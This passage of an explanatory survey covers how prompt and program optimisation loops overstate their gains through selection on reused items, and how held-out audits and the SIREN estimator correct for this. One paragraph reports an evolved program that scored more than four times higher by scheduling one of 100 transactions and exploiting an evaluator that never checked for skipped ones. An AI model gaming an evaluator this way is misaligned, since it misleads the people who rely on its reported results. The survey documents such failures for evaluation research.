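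The comparison also didn't include a gate with a valid guarantee. McNemar's test and PACE's test both assume one fixed candidate and fresh items, but these loops pick the best of four candidates and reuse the items. A gate that corrected for both would have accepted even fewer rewrites than McNemar's test did.

### Scoring the first and last versions on untouched items

A simple way to get an honest estimate of a run's progress is to set aside some items, leave them untouched during the search, and score only the starting and final instructions on them. With 64 such items this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items spends on its candidates. Hu and Tang compared this audit with two estimates that need no extra items, using 151 runs with an average true gain of 6.2 points:

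| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's report, corrected using its own logs | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 untouched items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 untouched items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The last column is the root-mean-square error, and all figures are in points. The correction from the logs shrinks each winner's lead over the other candidates. It can't correct for luck that all the candidates share, so it removed too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks.

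The 64-item audit is right on average, but sampling noise typically puts a single result off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the gain it measures. If the two instructions give different results on a fifth of the items, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.2/64}\approx0.056$. An approximate 95% interval then extends 11 points either way, and the Hoeffding radius, which requires no assumption about the variance, is 34 points. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

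Like any final test on sealed data, the audit is valid for only one use. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of program search for ranking systems, similarly recommends measuring the evaluation's noise before starting and using a held-out audit to determine what counts as an improvement.

### SIREN: reporting on a tuning procedure

An audit describes one finished instruction, but a developer comparing two optimisers needs to know how good the instructions they produce usually are. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define this as the expected score on a new item when someone runs the optimiser with a given budget and deploys the instruction it returns. Estimating that directly would require running the optimiser many times.

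Their method, SIREN, avoids the reruns by starting after the search has ended:

1. It freezes a shortlist of candidates from the search and takes a separate pool of items.
2. It splits the pool at random into two halves.
3. It scores the candidates on one half and gives higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. It computes the weighted average of their scores on the other half.
5. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.

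SIREN randomly reweights the items to get a confidence interval. Changing an item's weight affects both the candidates' weights and their final scores, so the interval includes the uncertainty from selection. The proof applies to large samples and requires the candidates' weights to change smoothly with their scores. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, always picking the top scorer reduced the coverage of a 95% interval to 89.8%, while smooth weights kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

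The guarantee covers the frozen shortlist and the weighting rule but not the variation between searches, so SIREN measures only part of the procedure that Zhang and colleagues set out to evaluate.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using 11 language models and two optimisers. On average, the top scorer's reported score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. Most of that difference arises because SIREN weights the shortlisted instructions very evenly, not because of the winner's curse. An instruction that answers 40% of questions correctly gets only about 11% more weight than one that answers 30%, so the reference value is close to a plain average over the shortlist. When they compared each method with the true performance of its own deployment rule, the average errors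 were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the top scorer and 0.24 for SIREN. A developer who will deploy only the top scorer should therefore test that instruction on new items.

### Other audits from 2026

A reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates and items produced it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes two searches on mathematics problems, each with a reported gain of 6 points. SkillOpt, which edits a page of written advice for the model, made 20 comparisons on 50 items. In a simulation where no candidate was better than the starting version, the best of 20 typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. SkillOpt's gain on held-out items was only 0.4 points. GEPA fully tested three candidates on 100 items, where luck alone would produce a gain of more than 4.9 points only one time in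 20. Its gain on held-out items was 4.4 points.

In other results, the error ranges from a mild overstatement of the gain to a change in its sign. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that gains of five to seven points on 20 medical consultations did not appear on 47 others. With a different model, Giummarra and colleagues saw SkillOpt raise its selection score on reading questions by 15.6 points while the held-out score fell by 3.2.

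Searches that write programs show similar errors. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) scored the best programs from 30 searches on programming-contest problems against the contests' private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system's private result fell by 1,610 rating points while its public score rose, although another system gained 1,606 private points.

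Choosing the final program on separate data helps. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) searched for faster formulations of scheduling and similar problems. Picking the final formulation on separate validation problems, instead of taking the fastest one in training, improved the test results of all ten search strategies. Each task had only eight validation problems, and 29 of the 173 formulations that beat the original in validation were no faster than it on the test problems.

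Some errors remain however much data the evaluator uses. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran each of three search strategies 40 times per task. On a task to schedule 100 database transactions, the best program scored more than four times as high as any previous result. It scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, and the evaluator did not check for missing transactions. A confidence bound would have certified this gain, because the program does score that high on that evaluator.

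The same runs show why comparing search strategies by their best score is unreliable. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, one strategy ranked last when Oved and colleagues compared single runs and first when they compared the best of 40.

Some searches have no selection error. When a search looks for the densest packing of circles in a square, the evaluator measures the one arrangement that matters, so there are no future items on which the result could be worse. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), showing agents the evaluator's code changed their circle-packing score by less than 1%. On signal processing, where new signals matter, showing the code improved one system's results on unfamiliar signals and worsened those of two others.

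The gains from adaptive search don't always justify the looser confidence bounds it requires. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling, in which a model writes every candidate from the same prompt without seeing any results, often matches evolutionary search while using far fewer tokens. In Michailidis and colleagues' experiments, independent sampling had the highest median speedup of the ten strategies, although it also cost the most. The ordinary union bound also covers all independently sampled candidates on one shared test set, because the results never influence them.
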